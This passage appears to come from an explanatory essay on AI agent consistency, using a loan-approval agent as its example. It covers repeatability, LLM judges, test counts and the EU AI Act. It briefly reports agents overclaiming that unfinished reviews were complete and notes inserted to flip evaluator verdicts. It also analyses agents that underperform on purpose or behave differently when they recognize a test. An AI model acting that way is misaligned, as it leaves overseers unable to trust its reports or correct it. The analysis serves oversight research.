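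Decision models are also highly repeatable. Five of them gave the same verdict on 96% to 100% of 50 repeated requests. But when Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer, nine of the 14 models reversed between 17% and 49% of their correct verdicts. A lender that let applicants write free text would have to test separately for this effect.

### Fixed procedures around the agent

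Some inconsistency arises when an agent carries out steps that ordinary code could do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play poker. Before each move, the model estimated its chance of winning, compared this with the price of staying in, restated a simple rule and announced a decision. In 13.9% of cases, it announced a decision that contradicted the rule it had just restated. Nearly all of these decisions were too cautious, so averaging would not have removed the error. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced the rate to 6.8%.

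Code that compared the two numbers would have removed all the overrides, including any that were good poker, since the rule was only a rough guide. It would not have corrected the model's estimates. A lender could likewise have the agent read the file and estimate the risk, and have code apply the cut-off. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tests this arrangement for software reviews, with a model that reports how risky a change is without being told how bad a mistake would be.

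The software that organizes an agent's work can have a much larger effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on the GAIA benchmark with three procedures. The first let the model alternate freely between thinking and using tools, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a checker, and the third made the model write a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the free procedure and 84% with the planner, actor and checker.

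That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures halves the difference to 14 points. The effect also varied between models. It was 6 points for GPT-5.5 on the same questions. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse when it had to plan everything first. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the procedure.

Starace measured accuracy, not repeatability. The free procedure also had different web browsing tools from the two structured procedures, which had identical tools and helped Opus about equally. Much of the 28 points may therefore come from better access to evidence (better cues, in lens model terms) rather than from using the same evidence more consistently.

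### Costs and tasks that cannot be averaged

Five runs cost about five times as much as one. A lender can save some of this money by stopping early when the first runs agree. Bahuguna took eight samples and continued to 64 only if fewer than three quarters of the eight agreed. This used 63% to 71% as many samples as always taking 64, with almost the same accuracy. With written rules, the lender pays once to write them and then runs them almost for free. Agichtein and colleagues paid $0.17 to $0.49 per query for their programs, which became cheaper than Sonnet after about 200 to 350 documents.

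Repetition is harder to use when the agent takes actions. A lender can average five ratings before deciding on a loan, but it can't pay out the loan five times and average the results. It has to separate the judgment from the action and repeat only the judgment, or let the agent rehearse in a copy of the system. Neither helps much if the agent can learn what it needs only by acting, for example by making an offer and seeing how the applicant responds.

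Averaging and voting may not work for open-ended tasks. Five letters explaining a refusal have no mean, and no two may be alike enough for a vote. The lender can have another model pick the best one, but that model has its own rule and inconsistency. It also can't pick a good letter if the agent wrote none. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found this limit even in competition maths, where answers are easy to compare. Choosing among sampled answers often failed because none was correct. Methods that produced new answers corrected some mistakes but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

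## What each weakness asks of oversight

How a lender should look for its agent's errors depends on which term of the lens model equation is low. Poor matching (a low G) produces the same errors on every run. An auditor needs to find such an error only once, and a new rule or retraining can then remove it. Poor repeatability makes the errors vary between runs, so the agent may fail today on a case it got right yesterday. When the outcome is hard to predict (a low R_e), even a perfect agent makes many errors, and closer supervision will not reduce them.

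Because a steady nonlinear rule also lowers R_s, the lender has to rerun the agent to find out whether its errors are scattered.

### What a second run finds

Agents A and B were both 90% accurate. A always failed the same tenth of its cases, while B failed at random on a tenth of its runs. Suppose each agent answers the same 1,000 yes/no questions twice, and the lender sends every case with conflicting answers to a reviewer.

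Agent A gives the same answers both times, so comparing the runs reveals none of its 100 errors. Agent B contradicts itself whenever one run is right and the other wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, or about 180. These conflicts reveal about 90 of the 100 errors from its first run, but miss the other 10 because Agent B repeats them in the second run. The reviewer reads 180 files to correct 90 errors because the first answer was right in half of the conflicts.

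Most real agents fall somewhere between the two. With accuracy a and repeatability r, an agent contradicts itself in 2 × a × (1 − a) × (1 − r) of the cases, and the second run flags a × (1 − r) of the first run's errors. On yes/no questions this share is the agent's error-incoherence, so that measure gives the lender the value of a rerun directly. For 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy:

| Agent | Repeatability (r) | Cases to review | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
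|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| In between | 0.60 | 72 | 36 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 180 | 90 | 10 |

The lender could also let a third run settle the conflicts. For agent B, the third run would be wrong in 18 of the 180 cases, which leaves 28 errors in total. A human reviewer would have to be right in more than 90% of these cases to do better. A reviewer who was right in 80% of them would leave 46 errors and cost far more.

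To find agent A's errors, the lender needs an independent standard, such as known outcomes or a careful officer's decisions. A random sample of 50 files has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one of the 100 errors, but on average it contains only five. Five may be enough if the errors have something in common. If all five concern applicants with a low income and a spotless payment record, the lender can send every such applicant to a loan officer until it has retrained the agent. If the errors have nothing in common, the lender finds them only in proportion to the number of files it reads.

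Steady errors also spread further, because every copy of the agent makes them. If five lenders use agent A, all five will reject any applicant it wrongly rejects at one. If they use agent B, the chance of five wrong rejections is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Similarly, when one agent checks another and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases, but a copy of A that checks A's work approves every error. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates.

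### How much a clean test proves

One passed test says little about an erratic agent. An agent that fails 10% of the time passes a single test 90% of the time, and it passes ten in a row 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1%, a lender needs enough clean runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. For other failure rates, a good approximation is three divided by the rate.

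| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

If one run fails, the lender needs 473 runs in total to reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. For severe failures, a lender therefore has to both test the agent and limit the damage it can do, for example by capping the size of the loans it can approve.

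These figures assume that each run is an independent draw from the work the agent will do. Three hundred clean runs on one application show only that the agent handles that application dependably. Agent A could pass all 300 and still fail a tenth of the lender's other cases. Designs that repeat runs on each of many applications fall in between. If r is 0.60, three runs on each of 100 applications estimate the overall failure rate about as precisely as 136 runs on separate applications.

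A lender that wants to know how often the agent fails should test many different applications once each. Running the same application again shows whether the agent's answer to it would change. If the agent is perfectly repeatable, one run shows what it will answer on that application until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

The lender also has to decide what counts as a failure. If it counts every default by an approved applicant, even an ideal agent will fail often, and any realistic number of tests will include failures. It should instead count departures from its lending policy, and judge the agent's predictions by achievement over many loans.

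### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

Suppose R_e is 0.40, C is zero, and the agent has the G of 0.90 and R_s of 0.80 from the worked example. Its achievement is then 0.29. Perfect consistency would raise this to 0.36, and so would better information that raised R_e to 0.50. Once the agent is consistent and has the right rule, only better information can help. The lender could ask for bank statements or verify the incomes that applicants report.

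Sending hard cases to a loan officer for another prediction does little good, since the officer sees the same file. It is more useful for the officer to decide whether to act on such a weak prediction at all. The officer might offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or accept the risk because the lender can afford some defaults.

This works only if the agent hands over the right cases. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers should count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the case to a person. But newer agents were no better than older ones at telling which GAIA tasks they had failed, so a lender shouldn't rely on the agent alone to choose which cases to hand over. The lender can also set fixed rules, such as sending an officer every application with a short credit history.

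### Overseers have a lens of their own

The lens model also applies to whoever reviews an agent's answers. The criterion is whether the answer is right, the cues are the file and the agent's explanation, and the judgment is the reviewer's verdict. Like the agent, a reviewer can have a poor rule or apply a good one inconsistently. The reviewer is now often another language model, and Yagubyan notes that such judges have become central to how developers evaluate AI systems.

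Some of these judges often change their judgment when they assess the same answer again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models each judged answers to MT-Bench's open-ended questions three times. Even the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Later studies, which used different tasks, found more consistent judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 questions ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 questions. On the other ten, pairs of verdicts on the same question disagreed about a third of the time.

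*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to real oversight. Claude Opus 4.8 read the reports of agents that had left part of a review undone and decided whether each agent admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed the review was complete. It read each report eight times and reached the same verdict every time on 705 of 774 reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed the review was complete or had only omitted the gap.

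In both studies, the overall results varied much less than the individual verdicts. Gemini picked the same overall winner in all ten rounds, and resampling Claude's verdicts changed each main rate by less than a percentage point. A lender can therefore use a slightly erratic judge to compare two agents over a thousand loans, but it should ask the judge more than once before using its verdict to decide one applicant's case.

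Repeating a question doesn't test the rule a judge uses to score answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same score on all three readings 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Qwen's scores agreed better with people's. For maths answers, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

The order in which a judge reads two answers is a cue that should have no weight. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both how well judges agreed with themselves on identical input and how often their verdict changed when the answers swapped places. These results are for JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs with reference verdicts. Self-agreement is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance:

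| Judge | Self-agreement | Verdict changed by order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable answers as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but was far more sensitive to order. It mostly makes the same error each time, so a lender that reran it on the same input would see almost nothing wrong. The stronger judges differ from the weaker ones much more in sensitivity to order than in repeatability, which was already high.

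Checking whether a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers normally means asking for every verdict twice, once in each order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict flips from a single reading. They fitted linear probes to the internal states of four small open models just before each verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict would not, the probe scored the first higher 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions from the judge's stated confidence, its answer probabilities, its choice and the lengths of the answers reached 78% and 51%. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without refitting.

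Such a warning is useful because the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict held but on only about half of those whose verdict flipped. A lender could request a second reading only where the probe predicts a flip, though Shaik and colleagues did not measure how much this would save. The probe needs access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models don't give their customers. As in the other multiple-run tests, a simple repeat would have missed the problem, since repeating the original order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

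Validation can also overstate how well a judge will do in use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The scores partly reflected which questions tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

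Much of the problem came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking it directly which was better raised that share from 21% to 61%, though some pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But Yagubyan found that judges comparing answers directly often name a winner when their own average scores show little difference, so a firm verdict may overstate the evidence.

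People are not a perfect standard either. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often verdicts conflicted when two answers were shown in the opposite order. For 20 graduate-level reviewers, the rate was 14.5% when the answers came from models of very different ability and 33.2% when they all came from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 7.2% and 25.0%, and GPT-5-Chat's were 14.3% and 43.6%. But different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between reviewers and probably overstate how often one person would change their mind.

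The human reviewers averaged 10.4 minutes on each of the harder comparisons. At that pace, the 180 cases flagged in agent B's second run would take 31 hours, and the reviewers would make errors too. Clear criteria may help. When Feng and colleagues had a model write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, conflicts fell by 16%. Panels of different models gave smaller gains, and debates between copies of one model usually made the verdicts less consistent.

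### Thresholds and legal requirements

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a restricted pilot into production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. These minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a loan officer who checks its work but unacceptable as the officer's replacement.

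Rabanser and colleagues don't propose specific thresholds, and a threshold on outcome consistency alone would be risky. Agent A scores 1.00 and agent B scores 0.64, so a threshold of 0.80 would admit A, whose errors can't be found by rerunning it. A lender needs a separate requirement for accuracy, and it should check accuracy for different groups of applicants, because consistent errors often affect one group. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers may optimize for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that good scores could become an excuse to deploy an agent too early.

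The European Union will soon legally require many AI systems to perform consistently. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main AI law, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. The Commission's *Article 15*, the text of the provision, requires developers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Developers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

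These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

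Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the law also leaves "consistently" undefined. They suggest it could mean that a measure such as accuracy should vary little over time. Agent B would pass that test. If it decided 1,000 cases a month, its monthly accuracy would nearly always stay within two percentage points of 90%, even though 18% of applicants would get two different answers if they applied twice. Standards writers will have to decide whether the law requires only stable average accuracy or also consistent decisions for each applicant.

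Article 15 allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems. A second copy of the same agent would count as redundancy but would not correct steady errors. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring separate accuracy measurements for the groups of people on whom a system will be used, which protects better against the kind of error agent A makes.

### Causes that the equation can't identify

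The lens model describes an agent's behaviour, but several causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent that predicts loan defaults ignores missed payments. It may not have learned that they matter. Its developers may have trained it to imitate loan officers who ignored them, so that it pursues the wrong goal competently. Or it may be able to predict default well but be underperforming on purpose. G, R_s and C could be identical in all three cases.

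The lender can mention missed payments in the agent's instructions and see whether the agent starts to use them. If it does so immediately, it was already able to read the cue. Probes can also show whether the agent encodes missed payments internally, but neither test explains why the agent ignored them. The right remedy depends on the reason, because more examples may help an agent that hasn't learned to use missed payments but could teach a deceptive agent which errors the lender notices.

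Scattered errors don't prove that an agent was trying to answer correctly, either. Even if most future failures resemble industrial accidents, an agent could hide an ability by answering wrongly at random, and its errors would look like ordinary inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user doesn't share.

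The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In lens model terms, the agent is using a cue that the lender left off the list. That cue has the same value in every test case, so no regression on the test results can estimate its weight, and reruns of the test will agree perfectly. To measure the cue's influence, the lender has to vary it, for example by mixing old applications with known outcomes into the agent's live work and comparing its ratings there with its ratings of the same applications in the test. This fails if the agent can tell the old applications from the new ones.
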